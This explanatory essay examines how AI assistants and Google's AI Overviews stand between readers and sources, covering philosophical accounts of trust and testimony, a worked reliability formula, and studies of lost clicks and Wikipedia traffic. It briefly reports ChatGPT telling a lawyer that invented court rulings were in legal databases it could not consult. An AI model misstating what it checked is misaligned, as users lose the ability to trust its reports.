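# How AI assistants that stand between people and their sources change whom people rely on for knowledge

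## Relying on others for knowledge, and what an AI go-between changes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Claude use a language model to answer questions in their own words. A language model is a program that generates text from the statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Many assistants now also search the web before they answer, and Google puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the links on many of its result pages. Like search engines and news aggregators, all these products are intermediaries. They stand between a reader and the original source (the page, article, paper or person that the information came from), and what reaches the reader depends on them. Philosophers have long asked whether people should trust what comes through an intermediary, and whom they are trusting when they do, and the new products have made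 these questions practical.

### One question in 2015 and in 2026

Suppose someone wants to know whether laetrile, a compound that promoters sold as a cancer remedy in the 1970s, cures cancer. In 2015 a Google search returned about ten links, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text from the page. The list might have included a national cancer institute's page, an encyclopedia article, a hospital leaflet, a shop that sold apricot kernels and a patient's blog. Google had begun to put a longer extract above some lists, but it copied the extract word for word from one page and named the page. The reader still had to decide which links to open and whom to believe, and could see that one of the sources was a shop.

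In 2026, an assistant answers in a paragraph that laetrile does not work against cancer and can cause cyanide poisoning, with two or three small links after the sentences. Most readers are better off not seeing the shop and the blog, but they also no longer see how the sources were sorted.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe this as a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read one answer in one voice. They ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, and the share that returned an AI answer in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. AI answers also tend to show fewer sources than ordinary search results. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. Google's ordinary results gave nine or ten links almost every time, while AI Overviews, where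 they appeared, cited seven sources on average. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cited a median of three when used with web search.

AI assistants also change what readers have to judge. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) lists five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they find online. They consider the source's authority, whether it reads like an expert's writing, and whether the claim is plausible. They also test the source on matters they already know and compare several sources. All five worked to some extent with a list of links. Style is a poor guide to a chatbot's reliability because its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, whereas a quack's page in 2015 often looked like one. Spot checks can also mislead. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 could give Magnus a good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science but make serious errors about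 a closely related one, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which it once said was named after James, Popper and Lewis. Someone who tested it on the familiar topic would have trusted it on the obscure one. Checking plausibility still helps readers reject bad answers, but it gives them little reason to accept an answer that passes.

His examples predate assistants that search. In the lawyers' case he recounts, ChatGPT told its user that invented court rulings were in legal databases it had no means of consulting; a 2026 assistant with web access can look such things up. Links therefore restore some of the lost authority, but that authority belongs to the linked page rather than to the assistant's answer. Comparison among sources is harder to restore, because a merged answer gives little sign of whether three links lead to three independent findings or to three copies of one press release.

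### Hardwig's argument for relying on experts

Neither the reader of 2015 nor the reader of 2026 has run a trial of laetrile. Both are epistemically dependent, meaning that their belief rests on good grounds that someone else has and they have not checked. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be fully rational, and laetrile is one of his examples.

Hardwig starts with an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim p, and a layperson, B, who has none but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing p. He holds that B then has a good reason to believe p too, though an odd one, since nothing B has is evidence for p itself. Learning that A has studied the matter shows only that A knows what A is talking about, and adds nothing to the case for p. For the same reason, a chain of people who rely on one another has to end in somebody who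 has the evidence. A motorist who takes a garage attendant's word that the oil is fine is in B's position. So is a layperson who could not carry out an expert's inquiry or weigh its results, and might not even understand them.

Hardwig calls B rational despite this weak position mainly because he finds the consequences of denying B's rationality paradoxical. A complex society has more relevant evidence than one person could take in, so if only a person's own evidence counted, many of our beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. To the objection that a responsible person thinks for herself, he answers that she could stop relying on some experts but not on all of them, and that trying to would leave her with cruder and less well-tested beliefs. Vetting the experts does not end the reliance either. A patient who asks another doctor about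 a cardiologist adds a third person, C, to the chain and now relies on C too.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that if the result counts as knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence for them or the knower is the group.

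He allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues, and when experts disagree, it is sensible to suspend belief. The argument also requires B to have good reasons, so merely taking A for an expert is not enough.

An assistant takes C's place in this chain. In Hardwig's example, the doctor recommends a cardiologist and the patient then goes to see the cardiologist. An assistant, by contrast, picks the source and also supplies the wording, and most readers never go to the source. So the reader now needs good reasons to believe both that A did the inquiry and that the paragraph on the screen matches what A found. Hardwig's argument fully supports relying on A, but it supports relying on the paragraph only once the reader has some grounds for believing that it matches.

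### Testimony, instrument reading or channel

What could count as such grounds depends on what an AI answer is, and philosophers and social scientists disagree about that. Some treat it as close to testimony, a person's word that something is so. Others treat it as an instrument reading, and others as a channel that carries the words of many human authors to the reader.

On the usual accounts of testimony, a testifier knows things, means to communicate them and can be sincere or insincere, which makes it hard to count AI outputs as testimony. Freiman (2024) therefore proposed a new category, AI-testimony, for outputs that meet three conditions: the content is a proposition, no other human takes a direct part in generating and delivering it, and the recipient experiences it much as human speech. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help. He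 imagines a student who generates several essays, picks one and hands it in. The professor learns something from the essay, but it may fail the second condition because a person chose the text. It is also unclear whether a search-backed answer meets that condition, since its sentences condense pages that identifiable people wrote.

Bell gives the fullest recent defence of treating AI answers as testimony. He proposes reasoning as if an assistant testifies, without claiming that it literally does. Scientists reason in this way from a model to the thing modelled, provided that the two share the features on which the conclusion depends and that no known difference undermines the inference. For example, people choosing between two experts in an unfamiliar field sensibly look at track record, bias and agreement with others, because these bear on which expert is likely to be right. They bear on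 two competing assistants in the same way, so the same advice applies. On this view, the reader trusts the assistant itself, as one trusts an adviser.

The main objection concerns what a speaker puts at risk. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it, and nobody does this for generated text. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that anything that makes assertions must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. Models straight from pre-training merely continue text, so they fail the first condition. Further training to keep answers close to their sources may fix that, but it is hard to see how a user could sanction an assistant. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* poses a dilemma in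 which either chatbots do not really speak or the notion of responsibility has to widen to include them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and call chatbots "proto-assertors".

Bell lists sincerity and vulnerability to consequences among the differences between people and AI systems, but thinks they rarely matter to the questions he has in mind. Vulnerability to consequences may matter more often than he thinks. If experts stay reliable partly because they would suffer for repeated errors, then a good record is weaker evidence about the next answer when it belongs to a system that suffers no consequences.

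Those who think of a chatbot as an instrument set aside questions about speakers and sincerity. Magnus starts from this view. He trusts a shop's website when it shows an item as out of stock, without supposing that the website believes anything, and he asks whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust. He adopts a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins that nobody should treat an instrument as a participant in social knowledge without a reason they could explain clearly. On this view, the reader's trust rests on the people who built and tested the device. People can trust a fuel gauge because the fuel in the tank moves the needle and because the gauge has been right before. Magnus argues that a chatbot has no comparable figure for reliability, since the rate of true answers varies with the product, the topic and the phrasing of the question, and the makers keep changing the product. This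 is a good argument against any single figure for "AI", but a much weaker one against a figure for one named product on one kind of task in a given month.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, hold the channel view, in which large models, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, are ways for people to get at what other people have written. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is connected through the technology to thousands of earlier applicants. Some information is lost along the way, and they compare a model to a compressed image of the texts that went into it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and Shalizi, adds that users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine when a collection of people stands behind it. On this view, a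 reader who relies on an answer is trusting those people, mostly without knowing who they are.

Whether that trust makes sense depends on how much of the original testimony survives. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits traces of people's testimony but not a testifier's standing. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than exact wording, the identity and origin of sources, or defeaters, which are facts that would undercut a claim if known. If the prediction holds, training preserves least well the details a careful reader would want to check.

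The channel view is the best starting point for an answer that comes with links, because each link leads to a specific page and often a specific author. But a channel can be good or bad, and people have to test it as they would an instrument to find out which.

### How a search-backed answer comes about

The process runs in roughly five steps, and something can drop out at each of them.

The model usually starts by turning the reader's question into one or more search phrases, and a slanted question ("how does laetrile shrink tumours?") can bring in pages that share its assumption. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which even rewording a question without changing its meaning altered both what a system retrieved and how good its answer was.

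In the retrieval step that follows, a search index returns candidate pages, and the software commonly cuts them into passages and ranks these by how well they match the search phrases. The assistant can then receive a passage without the date at the top of the page, a retraction notice, or the heading above it, such as "What promoters claim".

The selection step sends only some of the passages to the model. The answer shows no trace of the rejected ones, whereas the reader of 2015 could see the entries she did not open.

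The model then merges several passages into new sentences, often together with patterns from its training, and most of the damage to meaning can occur at this step. Suppose one passage comes from a medical review that found no sound evidence that laetrile works. The model may write that laetrile does not work, which is a stronger claim because it implies that trials were done and failed, when the review might have found no good trials at all. The practical advice about laetrile is the same either way, but it would differ for a new drug that nobody has yet tested properly.

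Huang and colleagues found that hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in the answers of GPT-4o-mini with web search than in those of the same model without it, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Because the comparison is with a model answering from memory, not with the cited pages, it does not measure how many of the sources' hedges were lost. They describe confident wording as preserved, but by their counts words of certainty also became rarer, by about 30% with web search and 50% in AI Overviews, which suggests that part of the effect is a generally plainer style.

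Rewriting can also reverse a finding. Aral and colleagues describe a case, found by University of Washington researchers, in which Google's AI results included the claim that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study behind the claim had found the higher risk among women who chose not to have an abortion. A sentence comparing two groups reads just as fluently when the groups are swapped.

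The last step is adding links, which the model may do as it writes, or other software may do afterwards by matching finished sentences to pages. Attribution, telling the reader which source a claim came from, can fail here because a sentence has no link, or because it draws on two pages and credits only one. Claim support is a separate matter of whether the cited source supports what the answer says. It can fail even when the link looks correct and leads to a real, respectable page.

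### Selecting and rewriting

These steps combine selecting content and rewriting it, two jobs that intermediaries mostly used to do separately. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, distinguish intermediaries that only influence which content people see from those that also change it before anyone sees it. A list of search results selects content, while a browser's summary button condenses an article the reader has already opened. An assistant that searches the web does both.

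Textbooks, encyclopedias and news agencies have always put other people's findings in their own words, and Hardwig's chains include many such go-betweens. But everyone who opens an encyclopedia article reads the same text, so when one reader finds a mistake, an editor can correct it for the rest. Magnus similarly argues that Wikipedia, whose anonymous authors once worried people as much as chatbots do now, became more trustworthy partly because its community adopted policies that made misinformation harder to introduce. An assistant instead writes a new text for each question, and the company that runs it may never learn that a given paragraph was wrong.

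When an intermediary only selects sources, readers can trust what they find in a known source as much as they trust the source itself, because the words are its own. They still have to consider what the intermediary left out. When the intermediary rewrites the source, readers can no longer rely on the source's record alone to judge how far to trust the text.

### The reliability of a relayed claim

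A small calculation shows by how much. Let r be how often the source is right on the kind of claim in question, f how often the answer reports the source faithfully, and u how often an unfaithful answer happens to be right anyway. Faithful answers are a share f of the total and are right as often as the source; unfaithful ones are the remaining 1 − f and are right with frequency u. The share of relayed claims that are right is therefore

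f·r + (1 − f)·u.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a source is right 95% of the time (r = 0.95), an AI assistant's answer is faithful to the source in 80% of cases (f = 0.8), and an unfaithful answer is right half the time (u = 0.5). The answer is then right 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86). A reader who trusts the answer as much as the source's record warrants would expect five errors in a hundred claims and get fourteen.

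The model's answer is right less often than the source by (1 − f)(r − u), where f is how often the model follows the source, r is how often the source is right, and u is how often the model is right when it departs from the source. Here the shortfall is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The best sources therefore lose the most accuracy from being relayed, and a poor source can gain. If the source is right only 60% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time when it departs from the source because it has better information from elsewhere, the answer is right more often than the source.

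| Case (invented numbers) | r | f | u | Share of relayed claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong source | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Strong source, more faithful answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Strong source for 70% of claims, weaker one (0.7) for the rest | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Poor source, well-informed model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The third row represents the common case where the reader recognises one reputable source among the links and credits the whole paragraph to it. The chance of an error also grows with the number of claims in an answer. If an answer contains five claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 77% (0.95 to the fifth power) when they come straight from the strong source, but only 47% when each claim has a 0.86 chance of being right.

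The formula makes the simplifying assumption that an answer is no more likely to garble a source's true claims than its false ones. It also uses a single u for every kind of unfaithfulness, although an answer that contradicts a reliable source is nearly always wrong, while one that adds a detail the source lacks may well be right. The audit by Xia and colleagues found that the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average browser summary, and that additions and loose phrasing far outnumbered contradictions. In that case, u is probably well above what a pure guess would give.

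### Trust transfer and calibrated trust

People judge an answer partly by what appears on the screen, and a familiar name beside a sentence is a strong cue. Trust transfer happens when trust in one party changes trust in another because the two appear together. Trust in a source can affect trust in the answer. For example, a cancer institute's name under a paragraph makes the paragraph more believable, even if the institute published nothing like it. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which links raised trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong. The answer can also affect trust in the source. A reader who catches a mistake may blame the institute named next to it, and a good answer may lead readers to trust an obscure site it links to.

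Calibrated trust is high where an answer is reliable and low where it is not. In the worked example, a reader who put 86% confidence in every answer would be correct on average across the hundred, but unable to tell the eighty faithful answers, which are right 95% of the time, from the twenty unfaithful ones, which are right half the time. A reader who trusts all hundred as much as the source can easily fall into over-reliance, which means accepting an answer when it is wrong. Someone who distrusts every answer after being caught out once makes the opposite mistake, and rejects 86 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones.

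The reader can sort the eighty from the twenty by opening the cited page and comparing it with the answer. This shows whether the answer is faithful to the source, but seldom whether the source is right, and it takes the time the assistant was supposed to save. Few people do it. In the July 2025 figures from the Pew Research Center that Huang and colleagues quote, Google users clicked a source inside an AI summary in 1% of visits.

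## Google's AI summaries and visits to the pages behind them

The Pew Research Center's 1% figure for clicks on sources inside a summary comes from the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. The Pew team describes its method in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a conference paper by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (July 2026). The panel members let software log the pages they opened, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. On 10 and 11 April the researchers repeated the searches to see which ones produced an AI Overview, then looked at where each person had gone next.

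About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also closed the browser more often after seeing a page with a summary (26%) than after seeing one without (16%).

The summary may not be what kept people from clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than for others. Nolan (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web*, reported from Pew's first release that 8% of searches of one or two words brought up a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's site, while someone who types "how long do eggs keep" wants a number, and might have left without clicking even before AI summaries existed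 if the number appeared in the text under a link.

Chapekis and colleagues tried to remove this difference with a regression that controls for a query's length, whether it is a question, whether it has both a noun and a verb, and each person's own habits, but the gap in clicks remained. By their coefficients, the odds of a click are nearly 50% lower with a summary for a two-word search, but only about 30% lower for a ten-word search with a noun and a verb. The researchers make no causal claim, since the regression doesn't account for why a person searched. They also had to infer whether a person had seen a summary from pages loaded ten days to six weeks later, and Google may have changed some of those pages by then.

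### An experiment that hid the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, the economists Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed the summaries for some people and not others. They wrote a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could alter a Google results page as it loaded. They recruited Americans between 7 and 27 January 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and followed each person for two weeks.

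Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Their browsing history also had to show regular use over the previous 20 days, which excluded people who used the machine mainly to fill in surveys. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 passed, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that reviewed the June 2026 revision of the paper. Agarwal and Sen also dropped 19 people who rated search results for Google.

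The extension randomly assigned each participant to a group. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent every search by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the first two groups, over 95% of people later said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

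Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches, or would have if the extension had not removed it. The table gives the April 2026 draft's results for those searches and for the rest. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid results rather than advertisements, and a zero-click search here is one that led to no organic click on an outside site.

| Average per search | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
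|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary: organic clicks to outside sites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced a summary: share of zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced a summary: clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Google produced no summary: organic clicks to outside sites | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no summary: share of zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The summaries therefore cut outbound clicks by 38% where they appeared. The June revision puts the cut at 39.8%, from 0.62 clicks per search to 0.37, and *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), an abstract for a seminar that July, gives the same figure. In that version, a summary raises the share of zero-click searches by 34.5%, from 54% without a summary to 73% with one.

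The two groups should behave alike on searches without a summary, since the extension had nothing to remove, and the small differences in the table are within chance. Those searches also allow a rough check on Pew's approach. People in the control group clicked 0.38 times on pages with a summary and 0.63 times on pages without, a gap of 40%. That is almost the same as the experimental effect, so the kind of question people asked explains little of the gap in this sample. Pew's own gap, 8% against 15%, is a little wider at about 47%.

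The two studies' figures for links inside the summary are closer than they look. Sen has said that these links drew 7 or 8% of clicks in the experiment, more than Pew found. But Pew's 1% is a share of visits, not clicks. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, so links in the summary drew about one click in nine. In both samples, people who clicked through from a page with a summary mostly used the list of results below it.

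### Where the lost clicks went missing

Nearly all of the loss came from searches where the summary was at the top of the page, as more than 80% of summaries were. In those searches, hiding the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). Agarwal and Sen point out that Google chooses the position, so searches with a summary lower down may differ in other ways. The summary reduced clicks most for the first-ranked result, where hiding it almost doubled them, from 0.12 to 0.23.

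The effect was larger among people over 37 and among those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools. People who said they trusted AI-generated information made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than others when summaries were shown, and about the same number when the extension hid them. But the difference in effect between trusting and less trusting people could be due to chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that trust in AI keeps people on the results page.

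Fewer clicks per search might not mean fewer visits overall if summaries led people to search more. People in the control group made 98 searches each in two weeks. People without summaries made about five fewer, but that estimate is compatible with anything from 22 fewer to 12 more. When they registered the trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen planned for about 1,500 participants, and a larger sample would have narrowed the range. The estimate for visits is more certain. On searches that produced a summary, people made about 16 clicks to outside sites over the two weeks when summaries were shown, and seven or eight more when they were hidden.

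Participants who no longer saw the summaries rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it almost the same as the control group did, at around 4 out of 5. In an interview that Seufert published as *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested that people read whatever is at the top, feel that it has answered them and stop, but are just as content to open a link when the summary is missing. He also warned that the survey came at the end of two weeks, so participants might not have remembered saving a few seconds on one search.

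After the main period, the researchers swapped the two groups, restoring summaries to people who had lost them and removing them for the others. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, and the results were similar, which makes it less likely that the effect was a brief reaction to a changed page. However, the experiment compares today's page with the same page minus its summary, not with Google's 2023 page, which often had an extract from a single site at the top. Chapekis and colleagues note earlier research in which such features also lowered clicks.

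### The AI Mode group

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. They also rated Google more than a point lower on satisfaction and on the quality of information. Based on these figures, publishers would lose even more visits if Google's search page turned into a conversation, which both authors think may happen.

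Agarwal and Sen call this part exploratory, mainly because so many people in the group dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed rival extensions that force Google to show plain web results, which the researchers also counted as dropping out. Those who stayed tolerated AI Mode, and they may also have been the people happiest to take an answer without opening anything. If so, the low click rate understates how often everyone else would click. Their ratings are probably too high, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had left.

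The researchers also counted a whole AI Mode conversation, which can include several questions, as one search with all of its clicks. This inflates clicks per search compared with an ordinary results page, but the figure for AI Mode was still lower. So the direction of the difference is fairly credible, but its size is not.

### Google's reply

Google has disputed the research, saying that Pew used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Liz Reid, a Google vice-president, called clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks", and her colleague Nick Fox said in May 2025 that from Google's point of view "the web is thriving". PPC Land collected these statements, and Reid's and Fox's predate the experiment. Google also says that summaries make searching easier, so people search more and discover more sites.

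The experiment addresses the complaint about the set of queries, because participants typed their own searches and were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not. An unusual mix of searches could change the size of the effect, but could not create a difference between two groups searching in the same way. The mix does matter for applying the result elsewhere. In the June revision, 71% of the searches are classed as informational, and the effect is clear only for those. There were too few searches for a particular site or aimed at a purchase to show a clear effect. The experiment did not include phones, where a summary may display no sources until the user taps to see more.

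Agarwal and Sen's revised paper tests Google's claim about click quality fairly directly. If summaries only removed idle clicks, the remaining clicks should on average be better than those of people who saw no summaries. But the two groups did not differ in how often visitors pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. Agarwal and Sen could not see purchases, and clicks on links inside the summaries were too few to study separately. Sen told Seufert that he had not seen Google's data and that Google might be measuring something else, closer to a sale.

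A two-week trial with a thousand people cannot show whether the web as a whole is thriving. It also cannot show whether summaries gradually lead people to search more often, because by January 2026 both the control and treatment groups had lived with AI Overviews for over a year and a half. Google has since made the links in its summaries more prominent and added a scrolling row of sources, and the effect of these changes is not known.

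Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, estimated in April 2025 that a summary reduced clicks to the top-ranked page by 34.5%. In February 2026, it put the reduction at 58%. These estimates may partly reflect other differences between queries with summaries and queries without them, and the experiment supports the lower estimate better than the higher one. However, the experiment found the largest losses for the first-ranked result, so an estimate for top-ranked pages alone should be higher than an average for all pages.

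### Wikipedia's search traffic

An experiment on individuals cannot follow what happens to one source over months. Wikipedia can be studied this way because it publishes how many readers reach each article from search engines and has the same articles in many languages. It also complicates the view that being named in a summary makes up for lost clicks. According to Nolan, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together received 15% of the citations in the AI Overviews that Pew collected.

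Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the staggered release of AI Overviews, which Google made standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not introduce in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. If summaries divert readers, English articles should lose more search visits from May 2024 than the German and French versions of the same articles.

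The paper compares 499,927 pairs of English and German articles and 530,873 pairs of English and French articles from December 2023 to December 2024. The averages below come from its October 2026 revision.

| Monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (paired with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
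| English (paired with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Traffic to English articles fell to 84.3% of its earlier level and traffic to the German ones to 89.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives 94.55%, so English visits ended up 5.45% lower than they would have been had they moved as German ones did. Against French the figure is 4.82%. Formally, the authors fit a model in which the expected number of visits R to article i in language l in month m is

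E[R] = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post).

Here α accounts for how popular each article is in each language, δ accounts for whatever affects both languages in a given month, and β applies only to English articles from May 2024 on. In the comparison with German, β is −0.0561, which converts to −5.45% (100 × (e^β − 1)). Averaging the two comparisons, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia gets about 100 million fewer visits from search engines each month.

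Most of the drop in the English row also appears in the German row, where readers had no AI Overviews. Some of it is probably seasonal, because the earlier period covers only winter and spring. The 5% is what remains after subtracting the shared drop, and it measures the effect of AI Overviews only if English and German traffic would otherwise have changed in parallel.

As a check, the authors pretended that the rollout had come in March 2024 and found no drop. The result holds only if any drift between the languages for other reasons after May 2024 was no more than 40% of the largest change between them in the months before, or 35% for French. That leaves little room, since the authors had only five earlier months to judge by. A third comparison, with Japanese articles up to August 2024, gave a fall of 16.5%. The authors treat it only as support for the direction of the effect, because the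 Japanese audience is so different.

Agarwal and Sen, who know an earlier version of this work, object that another event in the same period could have affected English readers more. For example, people in the United States may have taken up ChatGPT faster than people in Germany and France.

The experiment's 40% fall covers only searches with a summary on the page, while Wikipedia's 5% fall averages over every reader of the English edition, including those in countries without summaries and others who saw none. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%. With a 40% cut per summary, that would require summaries on roughly a third of the American searches that lead to Wikipedia, which is high compared with the 18% Pew found for all searches in March 2025. But an encyclopedia attracts the question-like searches that most often bring up a summary,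 and Google had extended the feature to more countries before the end of 2024, so the loss need not have been entirely American. The two studies are therefore compatible, though another cause may also have contributed.

Reddit seems to have fared differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study in which the numbers of comments and commenters rose in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. They suggest that the feature made Reddit more visible because Reddit rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results but often appears among the sources in summaries. Wikipedia already ranked high, and a summary pushes its link down the page. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of referrals.

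### The Wikimedia Foundation's own figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views from March to August that year were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025), the Foundation noticed an unusual surge of visits in May, apparently from Brazil, and found that they came from bots built to pass for people. It then improved its bot detection, and a recount showed a decline instead of growth.

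The 8% fall in Wikipedia's human audience covers every route to the site, and the Foundation blames social platforms as well as AI search, so the figure does not isolate the effect of Google's summaries. Its accuracy also depends on separating bots from people. The Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion views by bots and other nonhuman visitors in 2025. Bots mistaken for people inflate the human count, so if more were missed in 2025 than in 2024, the real fall was steeper than 8%.

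By April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's (2026) draft plan for the coming year described the falls in page views and in visits from Google as "a structural shift". A writer in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and sees a generational change instead: "Younger users don't search. They scroll." The writer cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that the site lost 23% of its visits between 2022 and 2025. That estimate doesn't show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT and AI Overviews arrived and short video grew during the same three years.

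### Readers who become editors

Wikipedia's editors come from among its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Earlier research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan gives this concern some support, as it suggests that a larger audience gives contributors more reason to write.

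In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia, up to July 2025. They separated edits to articles from edits to the pages where volunteers discuss articles and settle policy, and looked for a break in the numbers of edits, editors and newcomers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found some short-term changes but little evidence that the release altered the long-running trends. Those trends were already unhealthy, since discussion and policy work had been shrinking relative to article writing for years and a smaller core of people was doing more of it.

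*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that effects on readership vary by topic and effects on editing are muted. One of the studies it summarizes, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also describe, found that among recently created, popular articles, those that resembled what ChatGPT would have written lost more readers after its release. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

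On Stack Overflow, by contrast, where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of new questions dropped sharply after ChatGPT appeared, probably because people who would have posted a question could ask a chatbot instead. A Wikipedia editor who corrects a date or rewrites a paragraph isn't looking for an answer, so they have less reason to stop.

None of this tests AI Overviews directly. Reeves and colleagues' data include only 14 months after the American rollout, and they dated the break in the trend to ChatGPT's release. If readers take years to become editors, a shortage of new volunteers caused by the visits lost in 2024 might not be visible yet.

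Language models also make more work for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Estimates based on detection software suggest that machine-written text makes up a growing share of new articles. After long and sometimes heated debate, editors of English Wikipedia voted in March 2026 against allowing such text, and they now have to find and remove it.

### What a lost visit costs

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use a range of about $9 to $31 in advertising revenue per thousand page views. At those rates, a commercial publisher that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would give up between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so this rough estimate only illustrates the scale. It also leaves out the other pages that visitors would have gone on to read, and links between articles account for roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

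In an article for the University of Chicago site ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen list what a publisher loses besides page revenue when people don't visit: a chance to win a subscriber, knowledge of what its audience reads, and a name that people remember. They doubt that payment for each citation would make up for these losses. They also doubt that an opt-out like the one Britain has introduced would, because a publisher that withholds its pages still appears below whatever summary Google writes without them.

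The reader's loss is harder to measure. Someone who does not open the page can miss its date, its author's name and any hedges left out of the summary. People who clicked through with summaries hidden stayed as long as people who clicked through after seeing one, so if the measures of time and engagement are right, the lost visits were not all careless.

Visits also help readers judge a source. People who have used a site for years know how often it has misled them, and this is one of the better reasons a layperson can have for believing it. Readers who see the site only as a small link beside a paragraph don't gain that knowledge. Visits to Wikipedia can benefit others too, since a reader who notices a mistake only in an AI Overview may never find out that the article contains it and needs correcting.

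The time that a good summary saves counts against these losses, but neither study measured it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan caution that fewer visits do not by themselves make the public worse off.

### What clicks cannot show

The absence of a click shows little about whom a reader trusted. Two people might search for the side effects of a drug and see a summary that lists their national health service among its sources. The first has relied on the health service's website for years, sees its name and decides that the summary is enough. The second reads the summary without looking at the sources. Both searches count as zero-click, but the first reader has extended an existing trust in the health service to the summary, while the second is trusting Google, or just the text.

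Click data do not measure whether people believed what they read. Someone who finds a summary implausible and gives up is recorded the same way as someone who finds it convincing and stops. Pew's category for ending a session includes anyone who left the browser for at least five seconds, for any reason. Someone who distrusts the summary and types in the address of a newspaper they know also follows no link, and Pew counts that visit as leaving Google for another site.

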